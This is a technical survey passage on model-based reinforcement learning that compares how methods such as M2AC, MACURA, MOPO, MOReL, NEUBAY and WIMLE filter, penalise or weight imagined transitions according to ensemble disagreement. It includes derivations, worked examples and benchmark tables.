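$$u_k(s,a)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_k(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,p_{-k}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*_KL is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Because the score depends on which member made the prediction, M2AC can accept one prediction for an action and reject another. Suppose each of the three members predicts a standard deviation of 1 around its reward for B. The predictions of 0, 1 and 5 then score 1.3, 0.7 and 8.1. If M2AC rejects only the last, the average target falls from 2 to 0.5, and the policy correctly chooses action A, which is worth 0.8. But predictions close to the majority score lower even when the majority is wrong. If two members wrongly predicted 5 and one correctly predicted 0, the correct prediction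 would score 12.5 and the wrong ones 1.0 each.

Ranking also does not account for the overall quality of the batch. If four transitions have disagreements of 3, 3, 4 and 5, a filter that keeps the half with the lowest disagreement will accept the first two, however inaccurate they are. The same filter will discard two transitions even when all four are accurate.

M2AC can either stop a rollout at its first rejected transition or let it continue and store only the accepted ones. Continuing worked better, which Pan and colleagues attribute to more varied data. They also subtract a very small multiple of the score from each reward.

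On simulated robots, M2AC performed about as well as the best model-free agent after roughly a fifth as many real steps. It did no better than MBPO with one-step rollouts, but it did better with rollouts of 4 to 10 steps, where MBPO's returns dropped quickly. It also coped better when Pan and colleagues added hidden noise to the agent's actions, which left MBPO learning almost nothing on Walker2d. The share of imagined transitions M2AC kept hardly mattered, except that keeping 90% hurt performance in long rollouts.

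### A threshold that can reject everything

MACURA (model-based actor-critic with uncertainty-aware rollout adaption), which Frauenknecht and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a threshold instead of a ranking. It measures uncertainty as the average difference between the predicted distributions of each pair of ensemble members. MACURA discards the first transition whose uncertainty reaches the threshold κ and ends the rollout there. Otherwise, the rollout ends after ten steps.

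The threshold comes from the first step of the rollouts. These steps start from real states, so the disagreement there indicates what is normal close to the data. In each round *k*, MACURA finds the value *û_k* that 95% of the first-step uncertainties fall below. After *K* rounds, the threshold is the average of these values times a constant ξ:

$$\kappa=\frac{\xi}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat u_k$$

The threshold κ falls as the models improve. This suits training because an agent can learn a first policy from rough predictions but needs accurate ones to refine it. Fixed thresholds made training unstable on Humanoid, a simulated human figure.

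MACURA can reject even a rollout's first step. On Walker2d, its rollouts started very short and grew longer as the models improved, whereas M2AC's average rollout length stayed constant because the share of transitions it kept at each step was fixed in advance. MACURA also makes fewer SAC updates when it accepts fewer transitions, so the critic doesn't train too often on a small set.

The threshold adapts over time, but its scale, ξ, still needs tuning for each task. Frauenknecht and colleagues set ξ to 0.3 on Walker2d and 30 on Hopper. Very high values let the policy exploit the model's errors, and very low values also made training unstable, probably because the accepted data covered too few situations and the critic overfitted to them.

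Across five simulated robots, MACURA generally learned faster than MBPO and M2AC, and it often ended with higher returns than SAC. Replacing its threshold with M2AC's ranking clearly lowered performance on Humanoid, and replacing its uncertainty measure with M2AC's made training diverge. On a simulated pendulum, M2AC's uncertainty measure was noisy, and it was low in one region where the model was badly wrong. This agrees with tests by Lu and colleagues, in which one ensemble member's divergence from the rest was the worst guide to error.

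The comparison with other methods is less clear-cut because MACURA added correlated random noise to its actions in the real environment to explore more widely, while MBPO and M2AC acted without noise in the main results. With the same noise and a carefully tuned rollout schedule, MBPO matched MACURA on some robots. Frauenknecht and colleagues also had to write their own version of M2AC, had trouble getting stable results from it, and needed different settings for agents that acted with and without noise. Both filters also depend on a sound dynamics model, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that methods of this kind failed on the DeepMind Control Suite until they repaired the models' reward and state predictions.

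### Tracking how corrupted a rollout has become

MACURA checks each step separately, so a rollout can pass every check while small errors add up. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Infoprop, a method that keeps a running total of the estimated error.

MBPO picks a random member at each step, so differences between members add randomness that the environment doesn't have. Infoprop tries to remove it. It combines the members into one estimate of the environment's distribution, samples a prediction from a random member, and works out which next state that prediction most likely corresponds to under the combined estimate. Some doubt about the next state remains. For a single state dimension its variance is

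$$v=\frac{\sigma_a^2\,\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where σ*ₐ*² is the estimated randomness of the environment and σ*ₑ*² is the variance between the members' means. With σ*ₐ*² = 1, the remaining variance is 0 if the members agree perfectly, 0.0099 if σ*ₑ*² is 0.01, and 0.5 if σ*ₑ*² is 1. Infoprop converts it into bits of lost information and adds these up along the rollout. If it measures the state to the nearest 0.01, the last two cases lose 5.4 and 8.2 bits per step.

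A rollout ends when the information loss in any state dimension exceeds either of two limits. The loss at a single step must not exceed the 99th percentile of the losses on real recorded transitions, and the total over the rollout must not exceed 100 times the 1st percentile. The second limit lets a rollout lose about as much information as 100 of the model's best predictions. If the 1st percentile is 4 bits, the limit is 400 bits, which a rollout losing 5.4 bits per step would stay within for 74 steps. Because each dimension is checked separately, one badly predicted joint can stop the rollout, whereas an average over many dimensions could hide the error.

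On Hopper, Infoprop produced rollouts of up to 100 steps whose states were distributed much like real ones, while MBPO's data spread widely after only 11 steps. An agent trained on Infoprop's rollouts performed at least as well as MACURA on four robots, and clearly better than MBPO.

However, the method assumes that the members' average prediction has negligible bias wherever it trusts the model. If all the members make the same error, σ*ₑ*² is zero, the recorded loss is zero, and the rollout continues. The formula also limits *v* to at most σ*ₐ*², so if the members each predict almost no randomness but disagree strongly about the mean, the recorded loss is small even though at least some of them must be wrong.

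More accurate data did not always train a better agent. On Humanoid, performance became unstable late in training although the imagined states still resembled real ones. On Hopper, lowering the single-step limit from the 99th to the 97th percentile gave the most accurate data but unstable returns, while raising it to the 99.99th made learning steadier. Layer normalisation keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale, and adding it to the actor and critic made training stable even with the strictest limit. This suggests the critic had been overfitting, as it probably did in MACURA with a low ξ.

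### Seeking disagreement while filtering it out

*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses disagreement both to filter rollouts and to guide exploration. It builds on DreamerV3, an agent that learns from camera images and trains its policy entirely on imagined rollouts. Five small networks predict an encoded version of the next image, and the variance of their predictions measures uncertainty. The policy receives a bonus proportional to this variance, so it goes to places where real data would improve the model.

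The bonus also raises the imagined reward for doubtful predictions, so the filter has to remove the worst of them. Uncertainty normally rises along a rollout, so a single threshold would reject mostly late steps. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running mean and standard deviation for each step. They flag a state if its uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above the mean for its step, and discard the whole rollout if at least 25% of its states are flagged. A 16-step rollout, for example, is discarded if four or more states are flagged. Like M2AC's ranking, this rule is relative, so if all the rollouts become unreliable together, the mean rises and the filter may reject very few.

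On a motorway task in the driving simulator CARLA, the method reached an average reward of 476 after 100,000 training steps, against 375 for DreamerV3. It drove farther (502 metres against 391) but had a higher crash intensity (3,064 against 2,449). The filter and the exploration bonus each beat DreamerV3 on their own, and the combination did best, so the filter seems useful even without the bonus, at least on this task. The results on other tasks are harder to generalise because Liu and colleagues deliberately chose control tasks and Atari games on which DreamerV3 does poorly.

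### States at the edge of reach

Ending rollouts early can cause what Sims and colleagues call the edge-of-reach problem. Some states appear only at the last step of a rollout, and the critic's targets depend on its value estimates for these states even though it is never trained on them.

A two-state example, which is not from their paper, shows how values can then grow without limit. Suppose all rewards are zero and the critic's estimate is θ times a state's position. Every rollout goes from position 1 to position 2 and stops. With γ = 0.99, the target for position 1 is 0.99 × 2θ = 1.98θ, so each round of fitting nearly doubles θ. If θ starts at 0.1, it passes 90 after ten rounds, although the true value is zero. If the data also included a transition from position 2 with a target of 0, the best fit would multiply θ by 0.40 in each round, and the error would shrink towards zero. A negative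 θ would become more negative without that transition, but a policy favours states with high estimated values, so it favours overestimates.

To measure the damage under perfect dynamics, Sims and colleagues took MOBILE, a leading offline method that penalises disagreement between dynamics models, and replaced its learned model with the true simulator. With the true dynamics there is no disagreement, so the penalty disappears and every method that relies on one gives the same result. The table gives scores on the D4RL recordings, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert. RAVL (reach-aware value learning) is their remedy.

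| Recorded data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
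| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

MOBILE's average score fell from 96.7 to 38.5 when it was given a perfect model. The drop was severe on Walker2d and two of the Hopper datasets, but largely absent on HalfCheetah.

A simpler experiment isolated the cause. An agent moved around a plane with known dynamics, starting inside a central square, and trained on rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Its performance improved at first, but then it began heading for places it had never tried. After about 160 rounds of training, it reached the edge states and its performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary edge state regardless of the rewards. When Sims and colleagues corrected the values at only the edge states, which were 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

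These results cast doubt on the tendency to blame errors in the dynamics model when the critic's values explode in offline training. In the D4RL runs that Sims and colleagues checked, the model's rewards were close to the true ones, for example 2.37 against 2.44 per step on one Hopper dataset. They argue that disagreement penalties had been working partly by accident, since models tend to disagree far from the recorded data, where edge states are also more common. MOPO's penalty did rise with the critics' uncertainty, but correlations of 0.27 to 0.49 are only suggestive evidence. A method's success on these datasets therefore doesn't show that it prevents model exploitation. Sims and colleagues accept that model error can still be a serious problem where dynamics are harder to learn. Their experiments also cover only offline training, whereas an agent that keeps acting in the environment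 can visit edge states and later start rollouts from them.

### What replaces the rejected transitions

In the theory behind M2AC, real experience fills the gap. Pan and colleagues analyse an idealised rollout that uses the model until the first rejected state and action and continues in the real environment from there. If *Q*_mask is the value of this mixed rollout, the real value satisfies

$$Q(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_{\mathrm{mask}}(s,a)-\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon\sum_{t}\gamma^t w(t)$$

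Here *r*_max is the largest possible reward, ε is the model's largest error on accepted transitions (from 0 to 1), and *w*(*t*) is the probability that the rollout is still using the model at step *t*. With *r*_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, ten steps in the model can inflate the value by up to 19. If half the remaining rollouts leave the model after each step, the limit falls to 4.

No algorithm can switch to the real environment in the middle of an imagined rollout, so M2AC relies on real transitions from the buffer, which help only if the agent has been in similar situations. Filtering out imagined transitions doesn't necessarily give the real ones more influence. In Frauenknecht and colleagues' comparison of MBPO, M2AC and MACURA, every method trained on 95% imagined and 5% real data, so other imagined transitions replaced the rejected ones. By contrast, when WIMLE gives imagined transitions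 low weights, the real data in the batch has more influence.

Filtering removes the model's bias from an action's targets, but the critic extrapolates where there is no real data, and its own bias can be worse. In the earlier three-action example with C worth 1.2, a filter that rejected B's imagined transitions would leave B's value at 1.6, further from the true value of 0 than the 1.22 that WIMLE's weights gave.

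Filtering can also create new edge states. The last accepted transition of a stopped rollout leads to a state where the filter rejected the next step. If it rejects every action the policy tries there, the critic uses that state's value without ever training it. In online learning the agent may visit the state and learn its value, especially with an exploration bonus like the one in Liu and colleagues' method. An offline agent must assume a value for the unknown states. MOReL assigns them a large negative reward. RAVL trains several critics, ten for most of the D4RL datasets, and uses their lowest estimate in each target, because their estimates tend to differ for states they have never trained on. With learned models RAVL averaged 93.8 on the nine datasets, slightly below MOBILE. On tasks with camera images, Sims and colleagues got better results when they also kept a penalty for model disagreement.

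## Lowering the reward where the models disagree

A filter leaves the critic to guess the value of whatever it rejects. A reward penalty keeps the doubtful transitions and deliberately makes them look worse. The agent trains on

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where *u* measures the model's uncertainty, for example by disagreement, and λ is the amount of reward that one unit of uncertainty costs.

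Unlike a positive weight, a penalty changes the critic's target, so it can change which policy is best. In the two-action example, the models' predictions for action B average 2 with a standard deviation of 2.16, but B is actually worth 0 and A is worth 0.8. The penalised value of B is 2 − 2.16λ, so the agent chooses A if λ is above 0.56. This also corrects the Bellman target for an earlier action that leads to this choice, from 1.98 with weighting alone to 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.79.

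The penalty hurts the agent when the models disagree but are right on average. If B were truly worth 2, an agent with λ = 1 would still reject it and get 1.2 less reward each time than it could, however long it trained. If *u* includes the environment's randomness, the agent also avoids risky actions even when the model predicts their odds exactly.

### MOPO's lower bound

Yu and colleagues derived MOPO's penalty from a lower bound on the true return, assuming that the reward function is known. Let *J*(π) be the return of policy π in the environment and *Ĵ*(π) its return in the dynamics model. Let *V*(*s*) be the true return of π from state *s* onwards.

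1. Consider a rollout that follows π in the model for the first *j* steps and in the real environment after that, and call its expected return *W_j*. Then *W*₀ is *J*(π), and *W_j* approaches *Ĵ*(π) as *j* grows. The gap *Ĵ*(π) − *J*(π) is therefore the sum of all the differences *W*_(*j*+1) − *W_j*.
2. Two neighbouring rollouts differ in a single transition. Both reach the same state and action in the model, then one takes its next state from the model and the other from the environment. Both continue in the environment afterwards, so the difference depends only on the value of that next state:

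$$G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\text{model}}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\text{environment}}[V(s')]$$

3. Adding up the differences, with discounting, gives an exact expression for the true return as an average over model rollouts:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\gamma\,G(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

4. *G* contains the unknown function *V*, so it needs an upper limit. If no reward is larger than *r*_max in size, *V* is never larger than *r*_max/(1 − γ). Let *d*(*s,a*) be the largest gap between the model's average and the environment's average for any function of the next state with values between −1 and 1. Then |*G*| is at most *d* × *r*_max/(1 − γ).
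5. Assume that *u*(*s,a*) ≥ *d*(*s,a*) for every state and action, and set λ = γ*r*_max/(1 − γ). Then γ*G* is never more than λ*u*, and

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the return in the penalised model. A policy that scores well there must do at least as well in reality.

The bound also limits how much the agent gives up by being cautious. Let *U*(π) be the discounted total of *u* along π's rollouts in the model. The best policy in the penalised model, π̂, satisfies

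$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\max_\pi\big[J(\pi)-2\lambda\,U(\pi)\big]$$

One λ*U* is the penalty, and the other allows for a model that underestimates π's return by the same amount. Suppose the policy that collected the data has a return of 100 and λ*U* = 2, while a policy that strays further from the data has a return of 150 and λ*U* = 40. The first guarantees MOPO a return of at least 96, and the second only 70. Since the model trained on states that the data-collecting policy visited, that policy's *U* should be small, and MOPO should do about as well as that policy or better.

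The argument depends on the assumption in step 5 that *u* is at least as large as the model's true error everywhere. No ensemble measure guarantees this, because errors that all the models share are not penalised. Training will also steer the policy towards these errors, because the penalised model still overestimates the return there.

The λ in the proof is also too large to use. With *r*_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 99, so an error of *d* = 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99, almost the maximum reward. The penalty can be milder if *V* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between states. In a deterministic environment, *u* then only has to exceed the distance between the predicted and true next states, and λ is γ*L*. For *L* = 10, a distance of 0.01 lowers the reward by about 0.1. But *L* generally can't be verified, so Yu and colleagues tune λ, making it larger if *u* underestimates the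 errors and smaller if it overestimates them.

### MOReL's halting state

MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown instead of applying a gradual penalty. In theory, a pair is known if the model's predicted distribution is guaranteed to be within a total variation distance of α of the true one, meaning the two never differ by more than α in the probability of any event. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues use their threshold on disagreement. An unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of −κ at every step. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, HALT has a value of −100.

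Their main theorem bounds the value of a policy in this pessimistic model from both sides. With κ equal to the largest possible reward *R*, and leaving out a term for errors in the starting states, it reads

$$J(\pi)-\frac{2\gamma R\,\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}-\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]\;\le\;J_{\text{pess}}(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi)+\frac{2\gamma R\,\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where *T* is the number of steps before π first takes an unknown action in the real environment. Only the lower side contains *T*, because HALT can make a policy look worse than it is but not better. With *R* = 1 and γ = 0.99, a policy that reaches the unknown after 100 steps can lose up to 73 points of estimated value this way, and one that reaches it after 500 steps can lose 1.3. The α term is demanding. It is 19.8 for α = 0.001 but 198 for α = 0.01, when returns can only range from −100 to 100.

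Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over a halting state because the policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. MOReL nevertheless averaged 64.4 across twelve D4RL datasets, compared with 36.6 in MOPO's own paper. The two methods also train their policies with different algorithms, so this gap does not show which form of pessimism is better.

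Without any safeguard, Kidambi and colleagues' agent at first roughly matched earlier offline methods, but on three of four robots its real performance fell as training continued. MOReL improved steadily, and its value in the pessimistic model never rose far above its real value. But pessimism did not make up for poor data. When the data came from an untrained policy instead of a partly trained one, MOReL's return fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on Hopper and from 3,663 to 1,001 on Ant. Kidambi and colleagues also proved that every offline method must do much worse than the best policy in some environments if the data miss places that the best policy visits. In the worst case, MOReL's shortfall is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest possible.

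### Comparing penalties

Yu and colleagues tested four versions of MOPO's penalty on four tasks. Two tasks used ordinary mixed-quality recordings of HalfCheetah and Walker2d. In the other two, HalfCheetah had to learn to jump from recordings of it running, and Ant had to learn to run at an angle of 30 degrees from recordings of it running straight ahead. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over six training runs.

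| Penalty | HalfCheetah, mixed | Walker2d, mixed | HalfCheetah, jump | Ant, angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Disagreement between means | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 ± 148 | not tested | 3,819 ± 136 | not tested |

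The penalty mattered most on the new goals, which required the agent to leave the recorded behaviour. On the mixed HalfCheetah data it made the results steadier but no better on average. The size of its benefit on the jumping task is uncertain because plain MBPO, which also has no penalty, averaged 2,971 there over three runs.

Disagreement and predicted variance did equally well on the recorded tasks, and variance did somewhat better on the new goals. A penalty based on the true error, which no real agent could compute, raised the return by 9% on one task and lowered it slightly on the other. Better error estimates would therefore have limited value on these two tasks, perhaps because a prediction error matters only as much as it changes the return. Even with the penalty, MOPO could go only so far beyond the recorded data, learning to steer Ant at 45 degrees but failing at 60 and 90.

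Some of these gains may also come from avoiding edge-of-reach states, as Sims and colleagues argued, and not from preventing model exploitation.

### An ensemble without a penalty

ME-TRPO (Kurutach et al., 2018) uses disagreement without subtracting a penalty from the reward. It draws each imagined step from a random ensemble member, so the policy is trained on several possible outcomes where the members disagree. Disagreement lowers the policy's return only if some of those outcomes are bad. ME-TRPO trains the policy with trust-region policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can move it.

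Sampling alone would not stop the agent from choosing B in the two-action example, because B's average reward over the three models is still 2. ME-TRPO's other safeguard might. After every five updates, the algorithm tests the new policy in each model separately and continues only while the policy improves in more than 70% of them. Switching from A to B looks better in the models that predict 1 and 5 but worse in the one that predicts 0. That is only 67% of the models, so after a few more attempts the algorithm would stop training and collect real data. Each model counts equally, whether it predicts a reward of 1 or 500, which protects the agent from a single overly optimistic model. If all the models are too optimistic, the policy appears to improve in all of them and training continues.

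On simulated robots, ME-TRPO matched the best model-free agents using about a hundredth as many real steps. Like MBPO, it relied on fresh real data after each round.

### The case against pessimism

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent shouldn't be pessimistic about what it doesn't know if it can still learn after training. A pessimistic agent prepares for the worst environment that fits the data, so it never tries an action that might be much better than anything recorded. Their method, NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), instead treats the ensemble as a posterior, a set of hypotheses with probabilities based on the data, and maximises the average return over them.

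For this to work, the policy needs a memory. NEUBAY uses one ensemble member for a whole rollout instead of switching at every step, and its policy is a recurrent network that takes in all the states, actions and rewards so far. During training, the policy learns to infer from this history which member is generating the rollout and to adjust its behaviour. It can then use its history to adapt to the real environment in the same way.

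Ni and colleagues illustrate the argument with a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines repeated 100 times. Arm 0 pays 1 with probability 0.5. The data contain only arm 0, so the ensemble members disagree roughly ten times more about arm 1. A pessimistic agent with a large enough penalty always plays arm 0. The neutral agent tries arm 1 for a while and then settles on whichever arm is better. If this takes ten tries, the neutral agent earns 90 when arm 1 pays 0.9 on average and 46 when it pays 0.1. The pessimistic agent earns 50 in both cases.

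The argument holds only if the agent chooses repeatedly and its mistakes do little harm. In the original two-action example the agent chooses only once, so a neutral agent would pick B for its average of 2 and get nothing. If it could choose 100 times, it would try B once, see the reward of 0, and switch to the other action, losing only 0.8 out of 80.

The penalty also limits the critic's overestimates, and NEUBAY replaces it with very long rollouts. The value of the first state in a rollout of *H* steps depends on *H* predicted rewards plus the critic's estimate for the last state, multiplied by γ^*H*. With γ = 0.99, this multiplier is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Long rollouts therefore make the value depend less on the critic and more on the dynamics model. NEUBAY uses an ensemble of 100 models, with layer normalisation to stop the predicted states from growing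 without limit.

The method still uses disagreement to decide when to end a rollout, stopping once it exceeds the highest level in the recorded data. This typically allowed 64 to 512 steps. Stricter limits performed much worse. When Ni and colleagues set the limit at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, the average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, because shorter rollouts let the critic's value estimates inflate.

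### Where neutrality wins and loses

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets, which included the D4RL robots, a robotic hand that handles objects and a four-legged robot navigating a maze. Its success depended on the data, and it set a new best average score on seven of the datasets, though only three of these gains were statistically significant.

| Recorded data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
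|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderately varied | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow | 15 | 3 |

On average it trailed the best pessimistic methods, narrowly on the D4RL robots (80.1 against 83.6) and badly in the mazes (28.8 against 64.9).

Adding a penalty to NEUBAY itself gives a cleaner comparison because everything else stays the same. Small penalties left the D4RL average almost unchanged, and the largest lowered it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets. One penalty nearly doubled the score on a Hopper dataset from a partly trained policy, from 54.2 to 105.8, while even the smallest penalty ruined performance in the mazes. Removing the policy's memory lowered the D4RL average only from 80.1 to 75.8 and slightly raised the average on a similar benchmark, NeoRL. On these robots, most of NEUBAY's success seems to come from long rollouts and good models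 rather than from the test-time adaptation that helped in the bandit. Memory was essential only in the mazes, where the score without it was close to zero.

Pessimists can reply that their method suits the settings where people most want to use offline learning. If the data come from a competent policy, staying close to it loses little, and MOPO's theorem guarantees a result about as good. NEUBAY also did worst on narrow data from such a policy. If one bad action can wreck a robot or harm a patient, trying an unknown option even once is too risky. Ni and colleagues accept this and suggest restoring the penalty where safety matters. They also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is common in the field but impossible where deploying an untested policy is too dangerous.

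Pessimistic methods can also penalise only the disagreements that affect the predicted value. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) also treats the ensemble as a posterior, but tilts it towards bad outcomes. Its method, PhyB, draws ten models for each update and calculates the value of the next state each one predicts. It keeps the five lowest values, *qᵢ*, and averages them with weights proportional to exp(−*qᵢ*/β), where a smaller β means more pessimism. Suppose three models give values of 0, 1 and 5, and PhyB keeps the lowest two. With β = 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the critic uses a value of 0.27 instead of the three models' average of 2. If the models predict different positions for a robot but those positions have similar values, PhyB applies almost no pessimism, whereas MOPO or MOReL might penalise the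 action heavily.

Both papers report scores on the same twelve D4RL datasets. Averaged over the three robots, they are:

| Source of the recordings | NEUBAY | PhyB |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 31.9 | 30.7 |
| Partly trained policy | 79.7 | 93.1 |
| Mixture from the course of training | 94.0 | 90.3 |
| Partly trained and expert policies | 115.0 | 112.8 |
| All twelve | 80.1 | 81.7 |

NEUBAY is slightly ahead on three of the four kinds of data, and it trails on the fourth only because of one Hopper dataset. PhyB used the same settings on every dataset, which counts in its favour.

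Ni and colleagues find that heavy penalties hurt most when the data are poor, but Lin and colleagues conclude that poor data call for more pessimism. Lin and colleagues' evidence for this is thin. On the three datasets from untrained policies, a more pessimistic setting raised the score by 3% on HalfCheetah, left it unchanged on Hopper and lowered it by 5% on Walker2d. Their results on expert data are more consistent, with less pessimism raising all three scores by 1% to 5%.

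PhyB's tests also include a task with real randomness, which the simulated robots lack. The agent must sell an asset within a fixed time while the exchange rate fluctuates. PhyB scored 101.6 and MOPO 64.7. This fits the concern that MOPO's penalty, which uses predicted variances, lowers the reward where outcomes are random as well as where the models lack data, although some methods without such a penalty scored zero.

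### Seeking disagreement in the real environment

An agent that learns online can benefit from going where its models disagree, because the real outcome will correct them. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, therefore add the uncertainty to the reward instead of subtracting it:

$$r(s,a)+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma(s,a)\rVert$$

Here σ is the epistemic uncertainty about the next state, which Sukhija and colleagues estimate in practice from ensemble disagreement. The theory is similar to MOPO's. If the model's estimate of a policy's return is off by at most λ times the total uncertainty along the trajectory, subtracting that amount from the estimate gives a lower bound on the true return, and adding it gives an upper bound. Sukhija and colleagues proved that for a suitable λ, the upper bound holds for all policies at once with high probability.

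An agent that picks the policy with the highest upper bound either earns a high return or discovers that its models were wrong. With λ = 1, action B looks worth 2 + 2.16 = 4.16. The agent tries it and gets 0, which is 0.8 less than A would have given, but the models learn from the result and the bonus shrinks. Sukhija and colleagues showed that under certain conditions the average loss per episode falls towards zero. Their proof uses Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty estimates are reliable if the environment is smooth enough. Neural network ensembles have no such guarantee, and if every member wrongly agrees that an action is poor, the agent has no reason to try it.

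The bonus helped most where rewards were rare. MBPO failed on versions of two classic control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, but solved them with the bonus added. The bonus also helped a real remote-controlled car learn to park with a drifting turn in 20 attempts. Without it, only one of five training runs succeeded, and in the others the car learned to stay where it was. The bonus made little difference in simulated versions of the parking task that gave frequent rewards.

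SOMBRL adds its bonus to the reward, so its policy learns to seek uncertainty in imagined transitions too. MEEE uses its bonus only in the real environment, where the agent samples several candidate actions from its policy and takes the one with the highest sum of the critic's value and the models' disagreement.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, argue that transitions with low weights in MEEE still mislead the policy, and that the single-step disagreement MEEE uses to choose between actions is often too small to separate them. COPlanner instead simulates several steps ahead for each candidate action and adds up the predicted rewards and the disagreement over those steps. It subtracts the total disagreement from the total reward in imagined rollouts, adds it in the real environment, and chooses the action with the highest result. Suppose one candidate has a predicted reward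 of 10 and a total disagreement of 1, and another has 12 and 5. If each unit of disagreement counts as one unit of reward, the results are 9 and 7 in imagined rollouts, so the agent chooses the first. In the real environment they are 11 and 17, so it chooses the second.

COPlanner changes which actions the agent takes but not the recorded rewards, so the policy still learns to maximise the predicted reward without a penalty for disagreement. Wang and colleagues report average improvements of 32.8% on one set of simulated robots, 16.9% on another, and 9.6% on tasks with camera images. EfficientTDMPC, a planning method from 2026, also applies pessimism based on disagreement.

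If an agent avoids uncertain actions in imagination, its critic has to extrapolate their values, as it does with filtering. COPlanner also explores in the real environment, which can supply the missing outcomes. An offline agent can't explore, so if it only avoided uncertain actions in imagination, it would still need a penalty or another pessimistic assumption about them.

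## What the experiments show about weighting

In theory, confidence weights make the critic's updates less noisy and can give real data more influence, but they don't correct an error shared by all the imagined data for an action. The simplest way to test whether the weights help in practice is to train the same agent twice and change only the weights. The papers on WIMLE, MEEE and ReW-PE-SAC all include such comparisons, which together cover eleven pairs of method and task, all with simulated robots.

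### WIMLE without its weights

Aghabozorgi and colleagues ran this test on Humanoid-run. One version of WIMLE used its usual weights, and another gave every imagined transition a weight of 1. A third had the same kind of critic and policy but no dynamics model. They trained each version five times with different random seeds. The unweighted version learned more slowly than the weighted one, and early in training it could do worse than the version without a model.

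The test shows that the weights improved learning on this task, but not that disagreement was the reason. WIMLE's weights are never above 1, so setting them all to 1 also increases the overall influence of imagined data. If the weights averaged 0.5, a constant weight of 0.5 might have worked just as well. Aghabozorgi and colleagues don't report testing a constant weight equal to the average, or shuffling the weights among the imagined transitions, which would keep their average the same but break their link to disagreement.

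A version of WIMLE whose critic and actor learned only from imagined transitions performed slightly worse than the standard one. Real data in their training batches is therefore not essential to WIMLE's performance. But this version had no unweighted counterpart, so the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

Their tests of rollout length have the same problem. On Humanoid-run, performance improved as rollouts grew from 1 step to 4 and then 6, and it did not drop much at 8. On a task in which a humanoid robot runs over hurdles, training remained stable with rollouts of up to 40 steps. Aghabozorgi and colleagues credit the weights, but all these runs used them, and the stability could also come from WIMLE's multi-modal dynamics models. When they replaced these models with Gaussian ones and kept the weights, performance on Humanoid-run fell clearly.

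### Forty tasks with several changes at once

WIMLE's main results cover 40 tasks with ten seeds each. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. A score of 1 means the maximum score on the DeepMind Control Suite, a 100% success rate on MyoSuite (simulated muscles and hands), and the success threshold on HumanoidBench.

| Benchmark | Tasks | WIMLE, 500,000 steps | Best other method, 500,000 steps | WIMLE, 1 million steps | Best other method, 1 million steps |
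|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite | 16 | 0.812 | 0.730 | 0.871 | 0.846 |
| Its dog and humanoid tasks only | 7 | 0.803 | 0.601 | 0.897 | 0.864 |
| MyoSuite | 10 | 0.928 | 0.956 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| HumanoidBench | 14 | 0.715 | 0.488 | 0.898 | 0.799 |

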